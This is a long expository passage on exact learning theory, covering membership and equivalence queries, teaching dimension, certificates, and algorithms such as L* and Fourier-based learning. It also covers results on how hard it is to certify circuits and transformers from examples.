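*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) models this with limited membership queries, which are answered either correctly or with "I don't know". An adversary chooses which inputs go unanswered, and repeating a query gives the same reply. The learner's hypothesis must agree with the target on every input except those answered "I don't know".

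Their method identifies a monotone conjunction with at most nℓ + n + 1 limited membership queries, where ℓ is the number of "I don't know" replies. On 100 bits with five such replies, this is 601. The method has two phases:

- Starting from the all-ones input, it changes 1s to 0s and moves to any new positive example it finds. When an input goes unanswered, it also tries the inputs below it, meaning those with one more 1 changed to 0.
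- When it finds no further positive example, it goes back up from the unanswered inputs and queries the inputs above them. A "no" there rules out everything below, because a monotone conjunction that is false on an input stays false when more bits become 0.

Suppose the target is x1 ∧ x2 on four bits and only 1100 goes unanswered. The learner queries 1111 (yes), 0111 (no), 1011 (no), 1101 (yes) and 1100 (no answer). The target could still be x1 ∧ x2 or x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x4. The learner then sets the third bit back to 1 and queries 1110. The answer is yes, so x4 is not in the target. If 1110 had also gone unanswered, the two conjunctions would differ only on unanswered inputs, and either would count as correct.

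The adversary can force many further queries by refusing to answer on every input with at most c zeros. If the target has width n − c − 1, the only positive example that would still get an answer is the input with c + 1 zeros that has a 1 for each variable in the target. The learner has to find it among all the inputs with c + 1 zeros, and the adversary can answer no to each one, as it does for singletons. Angluin and colleagues prove that this forces at least C(n, c + 1) − 1 queries in addition to the unanswered ones, where C(n, c + 1) is the number of ways to choose c + 1 positions out of n. On 100 bits, the adversary forces 4,949 further queries by withholding 101 answers (c = 1), and 161,699 by withholding 5,051 (c = 2).

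The same paper extends the method to ORs of at most r monotone conjunctions, using on the order of r·n^r + n²ℓ queries. It also describes a 1994 model by Frazier and colleagues in which the teacher may not say "I don't know" when its other answers already determine the answer, and the learner must also reproduce exactly which inputs the teacher cannot classify. Frazier and colleagues gave an efficient method for conjunctions, provided there is at least one positive example.

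For conjunctions with negations, a learner that already has a positive example can often work around a missing answer. If 1011 goes unanswered in the running example, the learner can instead flip the third bit of 1101, which is also positive. The resulting query, 1111, returns no and gives the same information about x3. A target of width k has 2^(n − k) positive examples, so only a full-width target has no other positive example to use.

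### Disjunctions

A disjunction is an OR of literals. Its negation is a conjunction with every literal reversed, so a learner can handle disjunctions the same way by swapping yes and no. For example, 1001 is a negative example of ¬x1 ∨ x3, the negation of x1 ∧ ¬x3. Flipping the four bits of 1001 one at a time and querying each result gives yes, no, yes and no. Each yes means the flipped variable is in the target, and its literal is the one that is false on 1001.

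For disjunctions, the hard part is finding a negative example. A disjunction that mentions every variable is false on exactly one input, so every input satisfies at least one of any two such disjunctions. Angluin uses this fact and Lemma 3 to derive the lower bound of 2^n − 1 queries. The bounds in terms of width are the same as for conjunctions. A disjunction without negations is false on the all-zeros input, so identifying it takes only n queries.

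Pooled blood testing is a practical case of learning a disjunction without negations. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* traces the idea to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman on screening American recruits for syphilis. Each bit records whether a recruit's sample is in the pool, and the pool tests positive if it contains at least one infected sample. The empty pool is a negative example that requires no test. If ten of 100,000 recruits are infected and pools of any size give correct results, the halving method finds all ten with at most 181 tests.

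## Certificates and teaching dimension as a test for any class

Each lower bound so far relied on an adversary designed for one class. A more general method uses the fact that when the learner stops, its queries and their answers must rule out every concept in the class except the one it outputs. A set of labelled inputs consistent with only one concept in the class is called a certificate, or teaching set, for that concept.

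Four labelled inputs form a certificate for the running example x1 ∧ ¬x3 among the 81 conjunctions on four bits. The positive examples 1000 and 1101 agree only on the first and third bits, so a conjunction that is true on both can contain only the literals x1 and ¬x3. The negative example 0000 satisfies ¬x3, so the target must contain x1. The negative example 1010 satisfies x1, so the target must also contain ¬x3.

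### The teaching dimension

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studied a helpful teacher who knows the target and chooses the examples. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples this teacher needs for the hardest concept. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives Goldman and Kearns's result for conjunctions: a target of width r over n variables takes min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. Two positive examples show which bits don't matter, and r negative examples show that each of the other r bits does. A full-width conjunction has only one positive example, so its certificate has n + 1 inputs.

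The teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of membership queries. When a correct learner stops, its queries and their answers form a certificate for the target, so the learner has made at least as many queries as there are examples in the target's smallest certificate.

This bound is useless for singletons, which have teaching dimension 1 but take 2^n − 1 queries to learn. No two singletons share a positive input, so the one positive example is a certificate by itself. For conjunctions on 40 bits, the bound is 41 queries, but learning takes more than a trillion. The teacher can present a positive example immediately, whereas the learner may query many negative inputs before finding one.

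Adding the empty set to the singletons raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 2^n, because a certificate for the empty set must contain every input. The number of membership queries needed to learn the class rises by only one. The singletons were already hard to learn because a learner may keep receiving the answer "no", but without the empty set, no concept in the class gives that answer on every input.

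### Labels that fit no concept

Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, removed this blind spot by letting the labels come from any function. Let h be a yes/no function on the inputs, whether or not it is in the class. A specifying set for h is a set of inputs such that at most one concept in the class agrees with h on all of them. The extended teaching dimension is the size of the smallest specifying set for the h that needs the largest one. Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande (2026), in *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning*, trace the idea to Moshkov's 1982 work.

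For the singletons, the hardest h is "always no". If a set omits two inputs, the singletons at those inputs are both consistent with h on the set, so a specifying set needs 2^n − 1 inputs. If h is "yes" on any input, that input alone is a specifying set.

The extended teaching dimension is also a lower bound on membership queries. Suppose we answer a learner's queries with the labels of any h. While at least two concepts agree with all the answers, a correct learner must make another query, and that query counts toward its worst-case number because either concept could be the target. Once at most one concept is left, the queries form a specifying set for h, so the worst-case number is at least the size of the smallest such set.

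A learner that works in rounds achieves the matching upper bound. Let k be the extended teaching dimension and |C| the number of concepts in the class.

1. The learner lists the concepts that agree with all the answers so far. For each input, it finds the label that most of them give. These majority labels define a function h, which may lie outside the class.
2. It takes a specifying set for h with at most k inputs and queries them one at a time.
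3. If every answer matches h, at most one concept is left, and the learner outputs it. At the first answer that differs from h, at least half of the list drops out and a new round begins.

The list can halve at most log2|C| times, so k · log2|C| queries are enough. A good order within each round improves on this. Suppose the learner always queries next the input on which the most remaining concepts disagree with h. If the first mismatch comes at the i-th query, each of the earlier queries has removed at least as many concepts as now survive. The survivors are therefore at most 1/i of the list, so a long round also shrinks the list a great deal. Adding up the rounds gives, for k of at least 4,

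max(k, log2|C|) ≤ number of membership queries ≤ 2k · log2|C| / log2 k.

Arunachalam and colleagues credit Hegedüs and Moshkov with an upper bound of this form, up to a constant factor. For singletons on 40 bits, the simpler bound of k · log2|C| is 40 times the number of queries needed, and the sharper one is about twice the number needed.

The lower bound includes the counting bound, log2|C|, because the extended teaching dimension alone understates how many queries some classes require. Consider again the sets {1}, {1, 2}, …, {1, …, N}, which a learner identifies by binary search. Two neighbouring points, the first labelled yes and the second labelled no, single out one set, so the extended teaching dimension is only 2, but the learner needs ten queries when there are 1,024 sets.

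If every concept has a description of polynomial length, log2|C| is polynomial, and polynomially many membership queries are enough exactly when the extended teaching dimension is polynomial. Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues attribute this characterisation to Hegedüs in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*.

### The measures for four classes

| Class on n bits | Concepts | Teaching dimension | Extended teaching dimension | Membership queries |
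|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons | 2^n | 1 | 2^n − 1 | 2^n − 1 |
| Singletons and the empty set | 2^n + 1 | 2^n | 2^n | 2^n |
| Conjunctions (n ≥ 3) | 3^n | n + 1 | 2^n − 1 | 2^n − 1 |
| Parities | 2^n | n | n | n |

There are as many parities as singletons, but the n inputs that contain a single 1 identify any parity, as in the earlier four-bit example. Fewer than n queries can't be enough, even if a teacher chooses them. Each answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) gives one linear equation, with addition done without carrying, in n unknowns that record whether each variable belongs to the target. A consistent system of fewer than n such equations has at least two solutions.

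The n single-1 inputs are also a specifying set for any function outside the class, because any labels on them fit exactly one parity. For example, let h be x1 ∧ x2 on four bits. Its value is no on all four single-1 inputs, and the only parity that fits those labels is the parity of no variables, which is always no. One more query, on 1100, returns yes and shows that h is not a parity. In general, a specifying set and at most one further input are enough to prove that a function lies outside the class. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) gives the corollary that learning a class from membership queries is at least as hard as certifying that a function doesn't belong to it.

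### A fractional version of the measure

The upper bound above is much too high for parities. On 40 bits, it gives about 600 queries, 15 times the number needed. Arunachalam and colleagues define a fractional extended teaching dimension that gives a tighter bound, at least for randomized learners.

A specifying set gives each input a weight of 1 if the set contains it and 0 if not. Every concept except at most one must disagree with h on some input of weight 1. The fractional version allows any non-negative weights. For every concept except at most one, the inputs where it disagrees with h must have a total weight of at least 1. The measure is the smallest total weight that achieves this for the hardest h.

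For parities, a total weight of 4 is enough for any n. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so at most one parity can disagree with a given h on fewer than a quarter of them. If the weight of 4 is spread evenly over all inputs, then for every other parity, the inputs where it disagrees with h have a total weight of at least 1. The weights don't help with singletons. Each singleton disagrees with "always no" on a single input, so all but one of the inputs still need weight 1.

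Writing f for the fractional measure, Arunachalam and colleagues prove that a randomised learner can succeed with probability at least 2/3 using on the order of

f · log|C| / log(f + 1)

membership queries. For parities, this is on the order of n, which matches the true cost up to a constant factor. They also show that a quantum learner needs at least on the order of √f queries. For singletons, that is about 2^(n/2), so Grover's algorithm can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

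The fractional measure is also related to γ(C), the share of the remaining concepts that a learner can always eliminate with its best query. In the fractional version of γ(C), concepts can have unequal probabilities, as long as none has more than 1/2. The reciprocal of this version is always between f and 2f.

A class from the same paper shows that the upper bound depends on randomness. Its inputs are divided into q² blocks, for a number q. Each concept answers no everywhere except in one hidden block, where an unknown non-zero q × q matrix of bits determines its answers. The class also contains the concept that always answers no. Within a block, each "no" gives one linear equation in the q² matrix entries, so ruling out a block with certainty takes q² queries, and ruling out all of them takes q⁴. But the answer is yes for at least a quarter of the inputs in the hidden block. With q = 10,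 a deterministic learner needs at least 10,000 queries. A randomised learner can query four random inputs in each of the 100 blocks, which finds the hidden block with probability at least 68%, and then determine the matrix with 100 more queries.

Arunachalam and colleagues use this class and a more elaborate one to refute a twenty-year-old conjecture about how many queries a quantum learner can save in exact learning. The number of queries a deterministic learner needs can grow as fast as the logarithm of the number of inputs times the cube of the number of quantum queries, which matches the upper bound that Servedio and Gortler proved earlier.

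### Adding proper equivalence queries

Hellerstein and colleagues found the corresponding test in 1996 for a learner that can also propose hypotheses from the class. Hayashi and colleagues credit Hegedüs with obtaining the same result independently. In this test, a certificate must instead prove that a function has no short description in the class.

A class has polynomial certificates if there are polynomials p and q such that the following holds for all m and n. If a function on n bits has no description in the class of length at most p(m, n), then some q(m, n) labelled inputs of that function are enough to rule out every concept with a description of length at most m. The theorem is that polynomially many membership and proper equivalence queries suffice to learn a class if and only if the class has polynomial certificates. The theorem does not bound computing time.

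The majority function h shows why certificates are enough. If h has a short description in the class, the learner proposes it, and a counterexample eliminates at least half of the remaining concepts. If it doesn't, the learner queries the inputs in h's certificate. Every remaining concept disagrees with h on at least one of these inputs, so at least one answer differs from h and also eliminates at least half. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) gives the resulting bound as the certificate measure times log2|C|, rounded up.

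To prove the converse, we answer a successful learner's queries according to a function f that has no short description. Any hypothesis the learner proposes must differ from f on some input, which we return as the counterexample. Once at most one short concept is consistent with the answers, the labelled inputs collected so far, plus at most one more, form a certificate for f.

The singletons fail this test, because proving that "always no" isn't a singleton takes all 2^n inputs. Adding the empty set puts "always no" in the class. Any function outside the class then has at least two positive examples, which together rule out every concept, so the class passes with certificates of size 2, although its extended teaching dimension is 2^n. *Bounds in Query Learning* also replaces log2|C| in the bound with the Littlestone dimension, the number of counterexamples an adversary can force when the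 learner may propose any set. For the singletons with the empty set, this dimension is 1, whereas log2|C| is about n.

Hayashi and colleagues extend the idea to every combination of Angluin's six query types. If the learner knows a bound on the length of the target's description, polynomially many queries of the permitted types, each of polynomial length, are enough exactly when every set of two or more candidates has a query that eliminates at least a 1/polynomial share of them whatever the reply. If the learner doesn't know the bound, it can guess one and keep doubling it, but it then also needs to confirm that its hypothesis is right. A single equivalence query does this, but with membership queries alone, the learner needs a certificate for the hypothesis within the whole class.

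### Checking a model against a known target

Someone who knows exactly which function a model should compute, and wants to be sure that it does, is also confirming a hypothesis. A lower bound on learning doesn't apply to her, because a learner may need many queries only because it doesn't know which inputs to query. For example, if she knows that the model computes some singleton, she can check whether it is the intended one with a single query, on the string that the intended singleton contains.

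A lower bound on certificate size does apply to her. If she stops with a smaller set of correct answers, some other function in the class agrees with all of them. Choosing queries one at a time doesn't help, because she can predict every correct answer and so could have written the whole list in advance. She might find an error early if there is one, but she needs at least as many queries as the bound to confirm that there is none.

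The size of a certificate depends on what else the model might be computing. If the model is known to compute a parity on four bits, four answers identify which one. If it might instead compute a parity with one wrong answer, the checker has to query all sixteen inputs, because any input she leaves out could be the exception.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that the same jump occurs in models of computation much closer to neural networks. The proofs rely on a disjoint-disagreement principle. Suppose a class contains N alternatives that each differ from the target on some input, and no two of them differ from it on the same input. Then every certificate for the target has at least N inputs, because each labelled input rules out at most one of these alternatives.

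### One extra gate or attention head

A threshold gate adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. A threshold circuit connects such gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis consider any function that a threshold circuit with s gates and depth d of at least 2 can compute. They show that if the model might have s + 1 gates and the same depth, a certificate for the function must include all 2^n inputs.

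The proof uses the extra gate to override the circuit on a small block of inputs. The block consists of all inputs that match a chosen pattern on t of the n input bits. A single threshold gate can detect it. For the running example, "the first bit is 1 and the third bit is 0", the gate tests whether x1 − x3 is at least 1. Its output goes to the circuit's output gate with a weight large enough to override all other inputs to that gate. The extra gate outputs 0 outside the block, so the circuit's answers there stay the same. Inside the block, the modified circuit gives a constant answer, chosen to be wrong on at least half of the block.

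Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call the altered function a deceiver. The 2^t patterns give 2^t disjoint blocks. By the disjoint-disagreement principle, a certificate needs at least 2^t inputs, and t can be as large as n.

This holds for every function that the smaller circuits compute, including those that have small certificates within that class. One example is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one input bit is 1 or all of them are, which two threshold gates can compute. Among two-gate circuits of depth 2, its smallest certificate has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 inputs, which is 862 for 40 bits. Among three-gate circuits of the same depth, the smallest certificate for 40 bits contains all 2^40 inputs.

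Other kinds of circuit need to be slightly larger. For circuits of AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs, two extra gates and one extra layer are enough to detect a pattern on t bits and overrule the output. If each gate can take only two inputs, this takes up to 2t + 2 extra gates.

The version for transformers concerns a simplified model with limited numerical precision, in which each attention head averages only the values at the positions with the highest score. Each position carries a list of numbers, called coordinates, from layer to layer. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis add one attention head to the final layer and six coordinates to each position. Every function that the original architecture computes then needs a certificate of 2^t inputs in the enlarged one, again for any t up to n.

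Four of the six coordinates mark whether a position is outside the chosen pattern, matches it or violates it. The new head gives these positions scores of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. If any chosen bit is wrong, the head attends only to the wrong bits and outputs 0; otherwise it attends to the matching positions and outputs 1.

The last two coordinates carry copies of that output to the final score, where each adds or subtracts the largest number the format can represent. Two copies are needed because the model's answer is yes whenever its score is zero or more. If the original score were already the maximum, subtracting once would only bring it to zero, and the answer would still be yes.

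These theorems cover every function that some parameter setting can produce. They don't show that training would ever produce a deceiver, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier.

### Allowing some mistakes

Allowing the model to be wrong on a fixed or polynomial number of inputs barely helps the checker. A deceiver that overrules the target on a block with t fixed bits is wrong on at least 2^(n − t − 1) inputs. If that exceeds the permitted number of mistakes, the checker still has to test all 2^t blocks. On 40 bits, guaranteeing at most 1,000 mistakes requires at least 2^29 examples, or about 537 million.

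A tolerance stated as a share of all inputs takes far fewer examples to meet. On the order of log|H|/ε examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most ε, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. This is polynomial in n for the circuits and transformers here. But a 1% error rate on 40 bits still allows about 11 billion wrong answers, and they could all lie in one block.

### Experiments with binary addition

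Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested how these limits apply to recognising correct additions. Each input consists of two n-bit numbers a and b and a proposed sum z, and the correct answer is yes exactly when z = a + b.

The deceivers were first built by hand. Two threshold gates are enough to recognise addition, and a third can make the circuit accept every proposed sum when a has one particular value. This gives 2^n deceivers, one for each value of a, and no two are wrong on the same input. For n = 10, eliminating all 1,024 therefore takes at least 1,024 examples. Each deceiver is wrong on only about one input in a thousand, so it takes about 7,100 random examples to reduce the expected number remaining to one.

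They then trained 150 small transformers, with about 205,000 parameters each, at each of three operand lengths. During training, the models also received the correct sum bits, intermediate sums and carries. A model passed only if it made no errors on two fixed checks, one from the training data and one from the validation data. Each check included the correct sum for up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and every version of each sum with one bit flipped, which comes to 240,000 examples at n = 10. They then tested the models that passed on a set made in the same way from the held-out quarter of all pairs.

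| | n = 8 | n = 10 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Models with errors, out of 150 | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Median errors among those models | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Fewest test examples that expose them all | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The last row is the most relevant to certification. At n = 10, no two of the ten faulty models made a mistake on the same test example, so a certificate must include a separate example to rule out each one. At n = 12, the same was true of 40 of the 44 faulty models. Nobody planted these errors, yet they overlapped almost as little as those of the constructed deceivers. However, the overlap is known only for the test examples, and three operand lengths are too few to show how certificates grow for trained models.

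Choosing those ten examples requires knowing where the errors are. At n = 10, a checker who samples the test set at random needs 3,010,601 examples, nearly 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten models. Most of this number is due to one model that made only one error in the whole test set, because catching a single error with 95% probability requires sampling 95% of the examples.

The errors were not spread evenly, so a checker can do better by sampling where they are concentrated. For each pair, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis kept only the correct sum and the versions of it with one of the three highest bits flipped. At n = 10, this subset was a third of the test set and contained 65 of the 72 inputs on which at least one model was wrong. At n = 12, it contained 80% of such inputs, but one faulty model made no errors on it, so sampling only from this subset would never expose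 that model.

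## What equivalence queries, random examples and tolerated error change

The exponential lower bounds apply to a learner that must find the decisive inputs by itself and be right on every input. If another party supplies the decisive inputs, or if the learner may be wrong on a small share of all inputs, polynomially many queries often suffice.

### Counterexamples and the majority vote

Angluin describes a strategy that identifies any target in a class of N concepts with at most log2 N equivalence queries, provided the learner may propose any set of inputs, even one outside the class. The learner lists the concepts that agree with every counterexample so far and proposes their majority vote, which is the set of inputs that more than half of them contain. The vote is wrong on any counterexample, so at least half of the listed concepts are wrong there too, and the learner removes them.

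On four bits, each input satisfies only 16 of the 81 conjunctions, so the first majority vote is "no" on every input. Every conjunction is true on some input, so the reply is a positive example, which leaves 16 candidates. At most four more counterexamples reduce these to one. The learner needs at most five equivalence queries, compared with fifteen membership queries. On 40 bits, it needs at most 41, compared with more than a trillion.

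The learner needs fewer queries because the teacher compares the hypothesis with the target and returns the positive example that the learner would otherwise have to search for.

Listing every concept is impractical for a large class, and in some classes the majority vote has no short description even though each concept does. In her 1990 paper, Angluin notes that this is true of the families she uses to show that equivalence queries alone cannot identify automata or DNF formulas.

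### Deleting contradicted literals

For conjunctions, the learner can find the majority vote without a list. It first proposes the conjunction of all 2n literals, which is never true because it contains both x1 and ¬x1. After each counterexample, it deletes the literals that the counterexample makes false. For the target x1 ∧ ¬x3, a run might go like this:

| Proposal | Counterexample | Literals deleted |
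|---|---|---|
| all eight literals | 1001 | ¬x1, x2, x3, ¬x4 |
| x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ x4 | 1101 | ¬x2 |
| x1 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ x4 | 1000 | x4 |
| x1 ∧ ¬x3 | none | |

The proposal always contains every literal of the target, so it can be wrong only where it is false and the target is true. Every counterexample is therefore a positive example, and the learner never deletes a literal of the target. The learner deletes n literals after the first counterexample and at least one after each later one, so n + 2 equivalence queries are enough.

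This proposal is the majority vote of the candidates. After the first counterexample, the candidates are the conjunctions of any subset of the remaining literals. Suppose an input makes one of these literals false. Each candidate without that literal can be paired with the candidate that adds it, which is false on that input. At least half of the candidates are therefore false on the input, and so is the proposal.

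The learner needs the contradictory first proposal, even though it is not one of the 3^n conjunctions. If the learner could propose only those conjunctions, it would still need 2^n − 1 queries by Angluin's Lemma 2, because none of them is the empty set.

The same method learns k-CNF formulas, which are ANDs of clauses, each an OR of at most k literals. The learner starts with all possible clauses and deletes those that a counterexample makes false. This takes at most about (2n + 1)^k equivalence queries, or roughly 6,600 for k = 2 and n = 40.

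### Monotone DNF, step by step

Angluin's method for monotone DNF combines equivalence and membership queries. Each counterexample from an equivalence query satisfies a conjunction missing from the hypothesis, and the learner then uses membership queries to remove the variables that don't matter.

1. The learner proposes "always no" and receives, say, 1111. It changes each 1 to 0 in turn and keeps the change only if the answer is still yes. The answer on 0111 is no. On 1011 it is yes, so the second bit stays at 0. The answers on 1001 and 1010 are both no. The remaining 1s give the conjunction x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4.
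2. The learner proposes x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 and receives, say, 1101. The answers on 0101 and 1001 are no, and the answer on 1100 is yes, so the learner has found x1 ∧ x2.
3. It proposes the OR of the two conjunctions, and the teacher confirms it.

The run takes three equivalence queries and seven membership queries. The learner needs to try each bit only once per counterexample, because a change to 0 that makes a monotone target false still makes it false after other bits have become 0.

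Every conjunction the learner adds is in the target, so the hypothesis has no false positives. Each counterexample is therefore a positive example that satisfies none of the conjunctions found so far, and it leads to a new one. For a target with m conjunctions, the learner makes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries.

Without counterexamples, the same class takes exponentially many queries. Equivalence queries alone are not enough either if every proposal must be a DNF formula of polynomial size. Angluin's 1990 proof starts from the fact that any DNF formula with t conjunctions over n variables is either true on some input with at most √n ones or false on some input with at most 1 + √n · log2 t zeros. For 10,000 variables and 100 conjunctions, that means at most 100 ones or at most 665 zeros.

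Angluin constructs families of monotone formulas in which almost every formula is false on inputs with few ones and true on inputs with few zeros. These inputs are the approximate fingerprints that the adversary returns as counterexamples.

### Automata and the L* algorithm

Angluin's 1987 algorithm for finite automata, L*, also uses counterexamples to find new structure and membership queries to fill in the details. It tells states apart by adding the same ending to two strings. If the automaton accepts one result and rejects the other, the strings lead to different states.

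The learner keeps a table with a row for each string it is tracking and a column for each ending it has tried. It fills each cell with the answer to a membership query on the string followed by the ending. Strings with different rows lead to different states, and the learner treats strings with equal rows as leading to the same state. Before proposing an automaton, it makes two checks:

- If adding one symbol to a tracked string gives a row that no tracked string has, the learner starts tracking the longer string.
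- If two strings have equal rows but adding the same symbol to both makes their rows differ, the learner adds a column that separates them.

Once the table passes both checks, each distinct row becomes a state of the proposed automaton. If the proposal is wrong, the learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as new rows.

If the target automaton accepts only the string 101, the first membership queries are all answered no, so the learner proposes an automaton that accepts nothing. The only possible counterexample is 101, and its prefixes give the table four distinct rows. The second proposal returns to the start after a wrong symbol, so it also accepts 0101. If the teacher returns that string, the table gains a fifth distinct row for strings that cannot be extended to 101, and the third proposal is correct.

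Each counterexample adds at least one state to the next proposal, so learning a target with s states takes at most s equivalence queries. Servedio describes later work that extended this approach to multiplicity automata, a generalisation of finite automata. Those algorithms also learn decision trees and several restricted kinds of DNF exactly.

### DNF formulas with negations

DNF formulas with negations are much harder. For formulas with k conjunctions, Valiant's method of deleting clauses takes time on the order of n^k and uses only equivalence queries. In 1992, Blum and Rudich used both query types to reduce the time to a polynomial in n and 2^k. Several other methods later matched this, but none improved on it until Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*, reached

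poly(n) · 2^Õ(√k),

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Polynomial time is now enough for roughly (log n)² conjunctions, instead of only about log n.

Their hypotheses are weighted sums of features rather than DNF formulas, and the learner answers yes when the sum is large enough. Each feature is a small conjunction made of a "stem" and a few extra variables. A stem is one of the target's conjunctions with at most 2k literals removed.

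The learner starts from positive examples, finds candidate stems with membership queries, and adjusts the weights with equivalence queries. It has to choose the features while it learns. Alman and colleagues cite Razborov and Sherstov's result that, for k up to n^(1/3), any fixed list of features that works for every such formula has length exponential in k.

### Random examples instead of a teacher

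A teacher who can compare two functions on every input is rarely available. If the learner only has to meet the PAC criterion, it can use random examples instead. In place of the i-th equivalence query, Angluin has the learner draw

q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

labelled examples, rounded up, and compare the hypothesis with them. Any mismatch serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner outputs the hypothesis and stops.

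The learner fails only if it accepts a hypothesis with error above ε. Each random example agrees with such a hypothesis with probability less than 1 − ε, so all q_i examples in the i-th batch agree with probability less than (1 − ε)^q_i, which is at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many batches there are. The batches get larger because the learner may not know in advance how many batches it will need.

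With ε and δ both at 0.01, the first three batches contain 530, 600 and 669 examples. Learning a monotone DNF formula with two conjunctions over 1,000 variables therefore takes at most 1,799 random examples and 2,000 membership queries.

A learner can learn conjunctions without membership queries or even separate batches. For 40 bits, the earlier sample bound was about 4,900 examples, provided the learner can find a conjunction that fits them all. It can do this in a single pass by deleting the literals that the positive examples contradict.

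Singletons are just as easy. Angluin's learner draws

q = (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n · ln 2)

examples. If one is positive, it outputs that string. Otherwise, it outputs any string that did not appear. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample contains every string whose probability is at least ε/2. If the learner outputs the wrong string y instead of the target string x, neither appeared in the sample. The two strings then have a combined probability below ε, and they are the only inputs on which the hypothesis is wrong.

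The number of examples grows only linearly with n. For 40 bits, with ε and δ both at 0.01, it is 6,467. At most 2/ε strings can have a probability of ε/2 or more, so a tighter count replaces n · ln 2 with ln(2/ε), and 1,981 examples are enough for any n. If the learner may output "always no", it needs only 461.

Singletons also show that we cannot always turn a PAC learner into an equally efficient learner with equivalence queries. If every proposal must be a singleton, identifying the target exactly still takes 2^n − 1 equivalence queries in the worst case.

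### What membership queries add to random examples

Without membership queries, monotone DNF formulas are essentially as hard to PAC learn as DNF formulas with negations. In the reduction Servedio explains, a new variable replaces each negated literal ¬xi and takes the opposite value to xi in every example. This makes the formula monotone, so a learner for monotone DNF can work from the converted examples. With membership queries, the reduction fails because the learner may ask about an input that sets both xi and its replacement to 1, which corresponds to no original input.

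Membership queries also help when a target depends on only k of its n variables. Servedio reports no algorithm that learns from random examples alone, under arbitrary distributions, faster than trying every set of k variables, which is about 166 million sets for k = 3 and n = 1,000. With queries, the learner can take two inputs with different labels and change half of the bits on which they differ. The new input has a different label from one of the original two, and differs from that one on only half as many bits. On 1,000 bits, ten such queries find a variable that matters.

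To find all the relevant variables, the learner queries one input for each pattern of values on the variables found so far, and its hypothesis gives that input's label to every input with the same pattern. A counterexample therefore has a different label from the queried input with its pattern. The two inputs agree on all the known variables, so the halving search finds a new relevant variable. For k = 3 and n = 1,000, this takes at most 45 membership queries and four equivalence queries. The learner can again replace the equivalence queries with batches of random examples.

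### Small errors under the uniform distribution

If the learner knows the distribution in advance, it can ignore parts of the target that affect only very unlikely inputs. Learning a singleton under the uniform distribution takes no queries, because "always no" is wrong on only one of the 2^n inputs.

Long conjunctions in a DNF formula affect its answer almost as little. A conjunction with t literals is true on one input in 2^t, so removing every conjunction with at least 14 literals from a formula with 100 conjunctions changes its answer on at most about 0.6% of inputs. Servedio cites a 1990 algorithm by Verbeurgt that uses this fact to learn DNF formulas with polynomially many conjunctions from uniform random examples in time n^O(log(n/ε)).

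With membership queries, the learner can do better by approximating the target with parities. The target's Fourier coefficient on a set S of variables is the share of inputs on which the target agrees with the parity of S, minus the share on which it disagrees. If we write yes as −1 and no as 1, the target is exactly the sum of all 2^n parities, each multiplied by its coefficient. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

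The target x1 ∧ ¬x3 has only four non-zero coefficients. The coefficient is 1/2 for the empty set (whose parity is always no), {x1} and {x1, x3}. It is −1/2 for {x3}, because the target agrees with the parity of {x3} on only a quarter of inputs.

### Finding the large coefficients

Random examples are enough to estimate any single coefficient, but a function on 40 bits has about a trillion of them. In 1989, Goldreich and Levin found a way to search for the large ones, for use in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour turned it into a learning algorithm in 1993.

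The search divides the sets of variables into groups according to which of the first r variables they contain. The weight of a group is the sum of its squared coefficients. To estimate the weight of the group whose sets contain exactly the variables T among the first r, the learner repeats three steps:

1. It picks random values for the last n − r bits and two independent random settings of the first r bits.
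2. It queries the two resulting inputs, which have the same last n − r bits.
3. It scores +1 if the target's answer and the parity of T both change between the two inputs or both stay the same. Otherwise it scores −1.

The average score approaches the group's weight. Random examples are a poor substitute for these queries because two random examples almost never agree on a long run of bits.

The learner begins with all the sets in one group of weight 1. It splits each group according to whether its sets contain x1, then x2, and so on, and drops any group whose weight is too small. For x1 ∧ ¬x3 on four bits, splitting on x1 gives two groups of weight 1/2. Sets that contain x2 have no weight, so the learner drops them. Splitting on x3 gives four groups of weight 1/4. The learner then drops the sets that contain x4, which also have no weight, and only the four sets with non-zero coefficients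 remain.

The search stays small because the weights add up to 1, so at most 1/β groups can have a weight of β or more. Suppose the learner runs it for the same target on 40 bits, dropping groups with an estimated weight below 0.2. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the true weight, at most six groups remain after each step, and the search needs fewer than 480 estimates. A standard sampling bound gives about 18,400 queries per estimate for a 99% chance that all the estimates are this accurate, which makes just under nine million queries in total. Learning a conjunction of width 2 takes far fewer queries than that, but the same search works on any function with a few large coefficients.

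### Decision trees and DNF formulas

A decision tree reads one bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next. Each path ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. The size of the tree is its number of leaves. For example, a tree with three leaves computes the target x1 ∧ ¬x3. It reads x1 first, and reads x3 only if x1 is 1.

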